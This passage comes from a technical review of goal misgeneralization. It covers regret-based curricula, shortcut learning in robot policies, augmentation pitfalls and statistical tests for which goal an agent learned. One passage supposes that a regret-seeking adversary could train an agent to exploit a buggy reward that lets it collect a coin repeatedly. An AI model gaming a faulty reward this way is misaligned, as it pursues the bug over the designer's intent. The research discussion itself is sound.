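After each round of training, ACCEL, the other adversary, also copies the levels just used, makes 12 small random changes to each copy, and keeps the copies in which the agent's regret is high. In the main experiments, the changes could add or remove a wall and move the mouse's starting point, and in Keys and Chests they could also move a key or a chest. They could not move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore use these changes to make more distinguishing mazes once it had found one, but not to make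 the first one.

Both adversaries need an estimate of regret, and the difficult part is estimating the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators. The max-latest estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level and subtracts its current average return. The oracle-latest estimator uses the true maximum instead, which a separate program calculates. In the cheese mazes, the program only has to find the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting things. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so the oracle's results indicate what a better estimator might achieve.

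### Results in the mazes

With plain randomization, agents in Cheese in the Corner needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal. With either adversary and either estimator, they learned it when only 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some combinations worked with smaller shares. The adversaries generally picked distinguishing levels much more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts for an agent that ignores the cheese.

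ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. At that lowest share, its generator would have produced roughly 15 distinguishing mazes among about 1.5 million in Cheese in the Corner, but ACCEL kept producing more by editing the mazes it had.

Two further experiments suggest that the improvement doesn't depend on the proxy being easy to resist. Marking the dish on more grids, which had weakened plain randomization, barely affected how often the adversaries found distinguishing levels. At very low shares, plain randomization with 1.5 billion training steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods with 200 million. The adversaries do make training slower, because they spend extra attempts on scoring levels. A run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

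Robustness declined as distinguishing levels became rarer. Every combination except ACCEL with the oracle failed at some share of distinguishing levels above zero, and none could help when there were no such levels. Level replay with the max-latest estimator was the weakest combination.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than plain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate of the best return. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieves a high return there by chance. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but spends so long gathering keys that it has never opened more than one. If its best and current average are both one chest, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about two. ACCEL therefore treats the levels that would correct the agent as already mastered, and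 fills its buffer with edited copies of less useful ones.

Any estimate based on the agent's own record can detect a wrong goal in a level only if the agent has at some time done better there than it usually does. This can happen in the cheese mazes, where a mouse that still moves somewhat randomly will sometimes reach the cheese by accident. But an agent with a firmly established proxy goal may never succeed by accident in a long task that needs many correct steps.

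### Whether current methods find regret at all

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the two most common estimators of regret. Maximum Monte Carlo resembles max-latest but subtracts the return that the agent's value network predicts. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which outcomes exceed that network's predictions. They collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the robot never solved to levels it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo scores rose slightly with the robot's success rate, although high regret should go with failure. Positive value loss also gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered.

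Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor predictions by the value network, because the robot sees only its immediate surroundings. The max-latest estimator avoids this error by using measured returns, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes were fully visible, so the criticism doesn't apply directly to their results. Rutherford and colleagues also found that true regret worked very well in the one task where they could calculate it, if they excluded unsolvable levels. That supports the theory and indicates that the problem is in the estimates.

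To address this, they choose levels by learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. In the tasks they tried, this produced more robust agents than the regret-based methods did. However, learnability has a drawback as a defence against wrong goals, which the table shows by comparing it with regret. The table assumes a solvable level in which success earns 1 and failure 0.

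| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always runs past a coin on a high ledge has a success rate of 0% on that level. The level therefore ranks at the top by regret but at the bottom by learnability. Selecting levels by learnability might still work if it begins early, while the agent is inexperienced enough to hit such coins occasionally. This remains a guess, because nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization, according to Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

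Work published in 2026 has continued to look for better scores, without settling on one:

- Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They propose a new estimate and a new way to train a level generator, and report the clearest gains in larger environments.
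- *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of Rutherford and colleagues' findings.
- *PACE* (2026) makes a trial update to the policy for each candidate level and scores the level by how much the policy's parameters change. Its argument against regret is that it reflects what an ideal agent could do in a level, which may be far beyond what the present agent can learn from it.
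- *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of obtaining the best possible return. One method, FARR, trains a fresh policy for every setting it evaluates, which is accurate in principle but very expensive. Another, PAIRED, trains a single second agent and measures how far it outperforms the first.

If both agents in PAIRED have learned to run right, neither outperforms the other, and the estimated regret is zero again. In that case, the second agent doesn't solve the problem of judging an agent by its own record.

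Most of this research aims to make agents learn faster or perform better in unfamiliar levels. A score that helps with those aims may or may not help prevent wrong goals. By the PACE criticism, a level where the agent falls far short but currently learns nothing is a poor choice for a fast curriculum. Yet such levels may be the only ones where a wrong goal is visible.

### When the edits supply the missing levels

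Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran ACCEL with other editing rules, which differ in whether an edit can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

| Variant | What an edit can do to the cheese in Cheese in the Corner |
|---|---|
| Identity (the main experiments) | Never moves it |
| Constant | Always resets it, to a random square as often as the generator does and otherwise to the corner |
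| Binomial | Sometimes resets it in the same way and sometimes leaves it alone |
| Unrestricted | Always moves it to a random square |

The constant variant did worse than the identity variant, because most copies of a distinguishing maze reverted to having the cheese in the corner. The binomial variant came in between. The unrestricted variant filled its buffer with distinguishing levels under every training distribution and with either estimator. It prevented goal misgeneralization even when the generator never produced a distinguishing level.

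The algorithm seems to have discovered the flaw in the training levels by itself. Nobody specified that the corner was a proxy or labelled any maze as distinguishing the proxy from the goal. Someone who had never heard of goal misgeneralization might also naturally include edits that move objects. The same rule, "move any object to any free square", would expose a preference for the corner, for the middle of the maze or for squares next to a wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary would be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret.

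On the opposite reading, the designer still needed foresight to write the edit rules. The cheese could move because someone wrote a rule that moved it. In Cheese in the Corner, the unrestricted variant always applies that rule as its last edit, so nearly every edited maze is distinguishing before the algorithm has estimated any regret. The search didn't have to find anything rare. A designer willing to write that rule could have put the same randomization into the generator, and plain randomization works well when the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. The experiment therefore shows that edits can make up for a deficient generator, but not that regret can lead an algorithm to a kind of variation that no one provided.

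Keys and Chests strengthens this reading. Its unrestricted edit makes either the keys or the chests scarce, with equal probability. The researchers knew that the ratio of keys to chests separated the proxy from the goal, and they wrote a rule that changed it in a single edit. A more ordinary rule might add or remove one key or chest at a time. It could reach the same levels, but only if each intermediate level scored high enough to stay in the buffer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test such a rule.

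Each reading is partly right. In the cheese example, the designer needs to know that the goal is the cheese wherever it is, but she doesn't need to suspect that the mouse will prefer the corner. The adversary also spares her from working out which variations matter and making them common enough. This helps most with long lists of factors, where a revealing combination may come up in only 0.1% of levels. With a good estimate of regret, ACCEL might find such a combination and generate more levels that contain it. A designer with an adversary can therefore use a longer and less selective list.

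The list cannot grow indefinitely. Rutherford and colleagues warn that random generation in a vast space may seldom produce even a valid level, and Mead and colleagues' finding about larger environments suggests a similar limit. An experiment could separate the two readings better than existing ones do. One group would write the level space and the edit rules for a new game, knowing only its rules and purpose. Another group would train agents and look for proxies. If the adversary removed proxies that the first group had never considered, most of the foresight would indeed be unnecessary.

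### A reward that is right in rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' approach works only if developers can train the agent in the distinguishing levels that the search finds. Simulators and learned models of environments make this more plausible than it used to be. If no level available before deployment is distinguishing, the researchers suggest other approaches, such as agents that notice an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, though asking has drawbacks.

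Their other assumption, that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, may be harder to satisfy because the designer has thought least about those levels. They acknowledge that reward functions can be wrong in such corner cases and propose that future methods treat the goal as uncertain there.

A regret-based adversary could make a faulty reward more harmful than plain randomization would. Suppose that a bug in one level in a thousand lets the character collect the same coin repeatedly. Under plain randomization, the agent meets the bug so rarely that it may never learn to exploit it. But the best possible return in a buggy level is enormous, so an agent that takes the coin once and moves on has very high regret there. An adversary that calculated regret exactly would keep choosing those levels until the agent learned to exploit the bug. One that relied on the agent's own record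 would do the same once the agent had found the exploit by chance. Theorem 2 would still hold, but its guarantee would apply to the goal in the faulty code.

The same could happen with human feedback. In the example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer rewards an AI system for its judgements about code but misses subtle bugs. If the system judged the buggy programs correctly, the engineer's mistaken feedback would make it appear to fall short, and an adversary would look for more programs with bugs the engineer misses.

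A designer can check whether the adversary's levels have the right reward by looking at a few hundred of them from its buffer. These levels may also show what the agent has been doing wrong. In Cheese in the Corner, if the buffer were full of mazes with the cheese far from the corner, she could work out that the agent was learning a proxy she had not suspected when she wrote the generator, and which one it was.

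## How added variety can fail or mislead

A designer can add a lot of variety without breaking the link between the goal and a proxy, and can even create a new link. She can also break a link that the agent needs.

### Factors that vary together

The best-measured case comes from robots that learn by imitation. A vision-language-action model takes a camera picture and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It learns by copying demonstrations, without a reward, but it can still learn to follow a cue that always accompanies the right action instead of following the instruction, much as the agent in the coin example learned to head for the right-hand end instead of the coin.

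Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines many separately collected datasets into a pool of over a million robot episodes. In simulation, they told three of these models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead, a task found only in another dataset. Apparently the look of the scene determined what the models did, and the instruction had little effect.

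To find out why, Xing and colleagues measured how varied 27 of the datasets were. They used pretrained vision networks to turn the first picture of each episode into a vector of length 1. The diversity of a dataset $D_i$ is then

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\right]}$$

The exponential is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for very different ones, so a dataset has high diversity if two pictures drawn from it at random usually look different. The number $t$ sets how alike two pictures must be to count as similar. Disparity is the same calculation for pictures from different datasets, and dividing disparity by diversity gives a measure of fragmentation.

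All the robot datasets were far less diverse than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. Most of the datasets contained fewer than ten tasks. Their scenes were not very different from one another, since nearly all showed indoor tabletops, but they hardly overlapped. Of some 182,000 tasks in the pool, only 165 occurred in more than one dataset. Anything that reveals which dataset an image belongs to therefore also narrows down the task.

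A small example shows how this creates a shortcut. Suppose that a robot's training data contain two camera positions, left and right, and two tasks, fetching a tissue bag and fetching a snack bag. Xing and colleagues measure the link between the task $u$ and the camera $v$ by normalized mutual information:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u) + H(v)}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about a factor, in bits, and $I$ is how much knowing the other factor reduces it. If the left camera always films the tissue bag task and the right camera always films the snack bag task, each factor has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the other removes it. The measure is then $2 \times 1/(1+1) = 1$, and a robot could carry out every training task without reading the instruction. If all four pairings occur equally often, the camera gives no information about the task, and the measure is 0. A robot that ignored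 the instruction would then fetch the wrong bag half the time.

*APT* (2026) shows why training may not remove the shortcut of ignoring the instruction. If the picture leaves at most $\epsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, the lowest possible training loss without the instruction is at most $\epsilon$ higher than with it. With only two pairings, $\epsilon$ is zero. *APT* adds that training favours the policy without language because it is simpler, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the inequality.

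Including every pairing of camera and task doesn't by itself remove the link between them. Xing and colleagues derive a bound on the link that falls to zero once every camera and every task occurs in both datasets, but this can't be right as stated. For example, one dataset might use the left camera in 90% of its demonstrations and, independently, the tissue bag task in 90%, while the other uses each in 10%. Every pairing then occurs in both datasets, yet the camera still predicts the task 82% of the time in the combined data. The link vanishes only if the proportions of either cameras or tasks are the same in both datasets.

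In simulation, Xing and colleagues gave each of two datasets its own range of camera angles and its own starting positions for a bowl, then tested models with the combinations swapped. The models went from no successes to some when the researchers widened each range of angles or moved the two ranges closer together. But when they raised the number of angles from 2 to 10 and gave each of the ten tasks its own angle, so that each angle identified a single task, one model's success rate in the swapped tests dropped to zero.

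They then repeated the two-camera example on a real arm with $\pi_0$, a large pretrained vision-language-action model. Each pairing had 20 demonstrations, with both bags on the table. People watched videos of the swapped tests and scored each attempt 1 if the robot did the task paired with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, and 0 if it showed no shortcut. The second column of the table assumes the same number of demonstrations for each pairing.

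| Training data | Link between camera and task | Average shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairings | 1 | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third task filmed by both cameras | 0.4 | 0 | 75% |
| The same two, plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0 | 0.15 | 55% |

The third task worked well even though it did not supply the missing pairings. A robot could have fitted all the data by following the instruction for the third task and otherwise going by the camera. It is encouraging that $\pi_0$ did not learn to do this, but the data did not rule it out. The robot did somewhat worse with the generated views, even though they did supply the missing pairings. Perhaps it could distinguish generated pictures from real ones, since every real picture from the left camera still showed the tissue bag task. With ten trials per condition, the difference between the remedies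 may also be due to chance.

An ordinary test can easily miss that a model is relying on the scene instead of the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without any instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for a model that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could do almost as well from the image alone. A more useful sign is a score that barely changes when the instruction is removed. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found this in every model it evaluated. It also found that removing the object the robot had learned to handle in a given scene raised its rate of following a new instruction from 39.0% to 64.4% on average.

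*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that take the opposite shortcut, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement whatever the camera shows. If the cup is in the same place every time the robot is told to fetch it, the robot does not need to look for it. Breaking the link between scene and instruction would not correct this, because the object's position must also vary independently of the instruction.

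The remedy for correlated factors is to draw them independently, or to hold a factor fixed if nobody can vary it properly. This takes work with recorded demonstrations. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) points out that a designer can keep a picture and change its instruction, but may have no demonstration of the right movement for the new pair. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function instead of demonstrations, and a simulator can easily draw its factors independently. But filtering the results can make the factors correlated again. If a generator places coins and ladders independently but discards levels that nobody could finish, high coins will occur only where there are ladders.

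None of this requires knowing which shortcut a model would take. Xing and colleagues say they cannot identify the particular correlations that models trained on the full collection exploit. But checking the pairings requires a list of factors, and their image-based measure can show that a dataset is narrow without showing which factor needs to vary.

### Randomizing something the goal depends on

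A designer can also vary too much, for example by recolouring the red target that Mozifian and colleagues' robot arm has to reach. The result depends on what else is on the table. Suppose there is a red disc and a blue disc, and the arm earns a reward if it touches the red one first. If the program swaps the colours in half of the pictures but still rewards touching the disc that was originally red, the picture no longer shows which disc to touch, and no policy can succeed more than half the time.

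When there is only one disc on the table, the same recolouring teaches the arm to reach a disc of any colour. If the designer wanted it to reach only red discs, she could not detect the mistake from the training scores, because the arm still reaches the disc every time and earns full reward. She would see the mistake only when the arm had to choose between discs or leave a blue one alone.

Mozifian and colleagues offer the red target as an illustration and did not test it. In their own training scenes, they varied the background and table but kept the arm and target the same. They note that this is easier in a simulator, where a program can recolour the table alone, than with data augmentation, which alters finished pictures and often affects the whole image at once.

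Augmentation can severely reduce performance. When *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024) added it to an existing method for training simulated robot hands, the success rate fell from 77.6% to 1.3% on pressing a button and from 34.0% to 8.7% on moving an object. The paper attributes the drop to unstable training. It didn't separate changes to the target from changes to everything else, so the result is good evidence that careless variety can hurt but weak evidence about the red target in particular.

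Ko and Ok (2022) explain in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* how even a legitimate change can interfere with learning. A common method penalizes the agent for responding differently to the original and altered versions of a picture. An agent could avoid this penalty by responding identically to every picture, so the penalty can interfere with learning the task. Ko and Ok instead preserve the agent's responses to the original pictures while teaching it to respond the same way to the altered ones. This lets them postpone augmentation until reinforcement learning is over. Their algorithm can also use no augmentation if that gives a better return.

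The method deals with bad timing, but it can't correct a wrong change. For example, if the altered picture shows the blue disc where the red one was, an agent that keeps its old response will reach for the blue disc.

An abrupt change in the agent's behaviour when a picture changes may be a warning sign. *Don't Touch What Matters* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found that strong augmentation greatly altered both an agent's actions and its estimates of future reward. The paper's method disturbs the picture around each pixel in turn and measures how much the policy's choice of actions shifts. It then augments only the pixels that don't have an above-average effect. On a benchmark with unfamiliar colours and moving backgrounds, this method beat earlier ones in 7 of 10 cases.

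This method can fail because it measures relevance by what the current policy responds to. If a CoinRun agent reacted strongly to the end wall and hardly at all to the coin, the method would leave the wall alone and alter the coin. Training might become more stable, but the designer needs to vary the wall. She can avoid this problem by deciding for herself which features to preserve. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual rule that a transformation should preserve whatever is relevant to the task.

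Leaving every property of the target fixed isn't safe either. The main policy in *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* still worked with new tables, new backgrounds and colourful distracting objects, but failed when the target changed colour. If the task is to pick up that object whatever its colour, the designer should have varied the colour. The designer can check a change by showing someone a few altered pictures, without telling them the reward, and asking what the agent should do. If the person can't tell, or gives an answer that the reward would penalize, the designer should drop the change or correct the reward.

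### Cues that training never separates

Training can also vary the right factors but leave two cues correlated. In the yellow-line maze of Langosco and colleagues, training varied the line's position but not its colour or shape, and the agent later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. That figure comes from 102 runs and excludes cases where the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The training data gave no reason to prefer either object, so the preference must have come from something in the network or the training procedure.

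Poor visibility could explain part of the original agent's apparent preference for colour over shape, though probably not all of it. In a follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They first noticed that the original agent saw a shrunken picture in which the line disappeared about 50% of the time and the gem only about 20%. If these disappearances were independent, an agent with no preference that headed for whatever it could see would choose the gem about 65% of the time, compared with the 89% observed.

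In the simpler maze, where both objects stayed visible, most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents preferred the line. This seems to be because the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that uses the green grid will readily notice a green line but may miss a red one.

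With plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, although they differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. The explanation is incomplete, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why agents trained to find a red line, which shows up in only one grid against black, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

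A designer who had predicted that "the agent will follow colour" would have done well with the red line and badly with the green one. If she wanted the agent to seek lines, she could give the line a random colour in each level. This would make every colour grid unreliable, so she wouldn't have to predict which one the agent would use. She would also need to add gems that earn nothing, so that the agent has to choose. If she wanted it to seek yellow things, she would reward yellow gems and not red lines.

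Langosco and colleagues also suggest changing the network's inductive bias, but that seems risky as the only remedy when a new random seed can change the agent's preference. Comparing seeds is still useful, because if agents from the same procedure disagree about an ambiguous level, training has left the choice open. Agreement is less informative, since most agents chose the gem over the red line even though nothing in training required it. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a designer who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing such a case.

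## Testing which goal the agent learned

A designer who already suspects a proxy can test for it directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their maze agents in 256 non-distinguishing levels to check that they were competent. They also calculated the return the agents would have received in 256 distinguishing levels if the proxy had been the goal. When a competent agent received little of the intended reward in distinguishing levels, a high proxy return showed that it was pursuing the proxy.

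Researchers can't calculate the proxy return without knowing the proxy. A low score in unfamiliar levels might then mean either that the agent has the wrong goal or that it lacks the skill to complete them. A high score can mislead too, because an agent may reach the target by accident.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues measured failures of skill and pursuit of the wrong goal separately in CoinRun, using levels like those in training for skill and levels with randomly placed coins for the wrong goal. Only the second measurement depends on knowing that the proxy goal is to reach the end of the level, since it counts the runs that did so.

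A tester who has no particular proxy in mind can measure competence in ways that don't depend on the goal, such as whether the character survives, how far it travels and how quickly it reaches any object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the average length of an attempt. In their small maze, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one took 96. Most of their agents still reached an object quickly when they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, so their choices are some evidence of their goals. One agent did worse than random movement when both objects were lines that showed up in only one colour grid. It had lost the ability to find its way, so its choices there are little evidence of its goal.

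Averages can hide a mixture of the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent could be fully capable in more than half of the levels and stuck in the rest, and so have an average of 200 steps but a median of 4. They rarely saw this, but a tester can easily check for it by looking at individual attempts.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares a goal-directed explanation of a path with a mechanical one, but it still needs a list of candidate goals. In their grid world, the candidates were the accessible squares. That list covers any preference for a fixed place, so the tester needn't guess which place, but it doesn't include goals such as "gather keys" or "follow the wall".

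### Reaching the coin by accident

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin will still run into it in many levels, because the coin often lies on its route. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would get the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Any success above that rate is evidence that seeing the coin affects what the agent does.

This baseline doesn't require the tester to guess which proxy the agent may have learned. She only needs to hide the target, which she already knows. If the agent reaches the target's location as often as before, the target wasn't guiding it.

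Aligned AI's paper *CoinRun* shows why a raw score isn't enough to tell which goal an agent learned. A standard agent, trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so it's possible to get the coin more than half the time without seeking it.

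With 50,000 levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it needn't come from an attraction to the coin. Aligned AI thought it plausible that the trained agent, which had learned to avoid monsters and lava, simply got further through the levels and so passed more coins. Aligned AI then watched the agent play, and in one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

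The same agent with the coin hidden keeps all its skill at survival, so it is a stronger baseline than a crude program that only moves right. Aligned AI notes that the results of the two studies aren't directly comparable because the studies used different baselines.

The choice of baseline also affects how impressive a remedy looks. Aligned AI reports that its proprietary method raised the success rate to 71.70%, after a person had chosen between two candidate goals, and describes the new agent's improvement over the baseline as more than four times the standard agent's. If an equally skilled agent that ignored the coin would have scored 59%, the standard agent's improvement was nearly zero and the ratio means little. It is more convincing that the new agent went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall.

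Accidents also affect tests of which object an agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put a yellow line and an invisible object in their maze, and an agent heading for the line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated picking an object first in 80% of attempts as a full preference for it, since requiring 100% would have made a clear preference look mixed.

### Measuring preferences without naming a proxy

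A tester can offer an agent many choices and look for a pattern in what it picks, instead of checking for one particular wrong goal. Brown and Young (2026) did this on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object in randomly generated mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The object was black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for each step that didn't.

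Brown and Young trained twelve agents for 3 million steps, each on one of the twelve objects. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. For a later part of the study, they trained another 190 agents with added distractor objects that had no effect on reward.

For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. Training had never required the agents to choose between most of these objects, so they could have behaved erratically.

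To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the formula that chess organizations use to rate players:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between, and 24 scores summarized most of what 276 tests had measured.

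Consistent preferences aren't necessarily the intended ones. The test also detects only preferences among objects. An agent that headed for a corner regardless of what the maze contained would probably reach both objects about equally often, so the calculation would exclude many of its results as near-ties.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. In the yellow-line maze of Langosco and colleagues, colour had seemed to matter more than shape, so a designer can't rely on a general rule about which feature a network will follow.

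Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new one. For example, an agent that learned to seek a red object before training on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. A test based only on the latest training environment could therefore miss a goal learned in an earlier one.

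### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences without testing the agent. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a vector $w$ of ten numbers and simulates how training changes it. The vector $\phi$ describes an object by marking its colour and shape, and the object's value is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ expresses how readily the network learns each feature and how learning one affects the others. If an agent has to choose between objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that it reaches $a$ is

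$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. Simulated training on a goal with features $\phi_g$ changes $w$ until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, $1/\tau$. Without distractors, this gives

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^T\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi_g$$

A second stage of training starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced. Under the formula, early goals persist because training on a new goal moves $w$ only in the direction $S^T\phi_g$ and leaves the rest unchanged. A feature shared by both goals also limits what the agent learns about a new feature. If the agent already values red highly, its value for a red cross starts close to the required value, so $w$ changes little and the agent learns little about crosses.

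With Brown and Young's fitted values, an agent trained only on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.57 and a red ring a value of −1.34. The formula predicts that an agent choosing between these two will reach the blue cross in about 58% of attempts, the red ring in 9% and neither in 33%.

The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded attempts where the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted agents with two stages much better than guessing did.

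The fitted model could help a designer decide what to randomize first. If she wants an agent to seek red things and plans to train it on red crosses, the model predicts that the agent will mostly follow the shape, so she should vary the shape. If she wants it to seek crosses of any colour, varying the colour is less urgent. The model would also give her reason to look at features that were rewarded only in an early stage of training.

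But she would be using knowledge of the failure, which Brown and Young obtained by training and testing hundreds of agents on closely related tasks. She would also have to list the features herself, and a model that describes objects only by colour and shape can't predict a preference for corners. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone can change an agent's preference, the predictions may be more useful for planning a test than for replacing it.

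### Reserving factors for the test

Testing an agent by varying a factor that was randomized in training shows whether the training worked for that factor, but it reveals little about whether the agent would cope with a change the designer left out. To find out, the designer can deliberately leave some factors out of training and vary them only in the test, as researchers have done with disturbances for tool-using language-model agents.

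1. Choose the factors to reserve by drawing lots, so as not to favour those that seem harmless. Hold each at its usual value throughout training.
2. Before testing, write down what counts as success, what counts as competence and how many levels the test will use.
3. Test the agent in ordinary levels to make sure that it is competent there.
4. Make copies of these levels in which only one reserved factor changes, and repeat this for each reserved factor. A drop in success then points to a particular factor.
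5. Vary all the reserved factors together, drawing each independently, because some proxies fail only when several things change at once.
6. Hide the target in some levels to measure accidental success.
7. Repeat the test on agents trained with other random seeds.

Because the fourth step runs the agent in matched versions of the same level, the tester can focus on the levels where the outcomes differ. Suppose the agent collects the coin in 40 levels only when it is in its usual place, and in 2 levels only when it is elsewhere. That 40-to-2 split is strong evidence that moving the coin matters, regardless of how many levels the agent passed or failed both times. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes McNemar's test, a standard method for such comparisons.

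Training can't correct a proxy that only the reserved factor would expose. If the agent fails the test, the designer will probably add the factor to training, and it will no longer test how the agent handles something new. After a successful test, she could train a final agent on every factor, but the evidence would then be about her training procedure, and nobody would have tested the final agent itself on an unfamiliar factor.

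### What 300 levels without a failure can show

Suppose that an agent fails in a proportion $p$ of the levels that the test generator can produce. If the tester draws $n$ levels independently, the agent passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still allow a perfect result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

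If an agent completes 300 test levels without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence. The bound is much weaker for the small numbers of trials common in robotics. *Physical AI* gives it as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies such bounds to reinforcement learning, calculates that at 90% confidence, about 45 attempts without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5%.

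A single failure in 300 levels raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate only from about 1% to about 1.6%. It may still be the most informative result of the test, because the designer can look at the level and work out what the agent was doing.

If she tests ten reserved factors separately and wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, she can allow each bound a 0.5% chance of being wrong. She then needs 528 levels per factor without a failure to bound each failure rate at 1%, compared with 299 if she tests a single factor.

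The formula assumes independent levels, and 300 levels that share ten layouts may contain much less information than 300 new ones. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can likewise be correlated when they share a set-up or operator. It also warns that bounds of this kind aren't valid if a tester stops whenever the results look good, so she should fix the number of levels beforehand.

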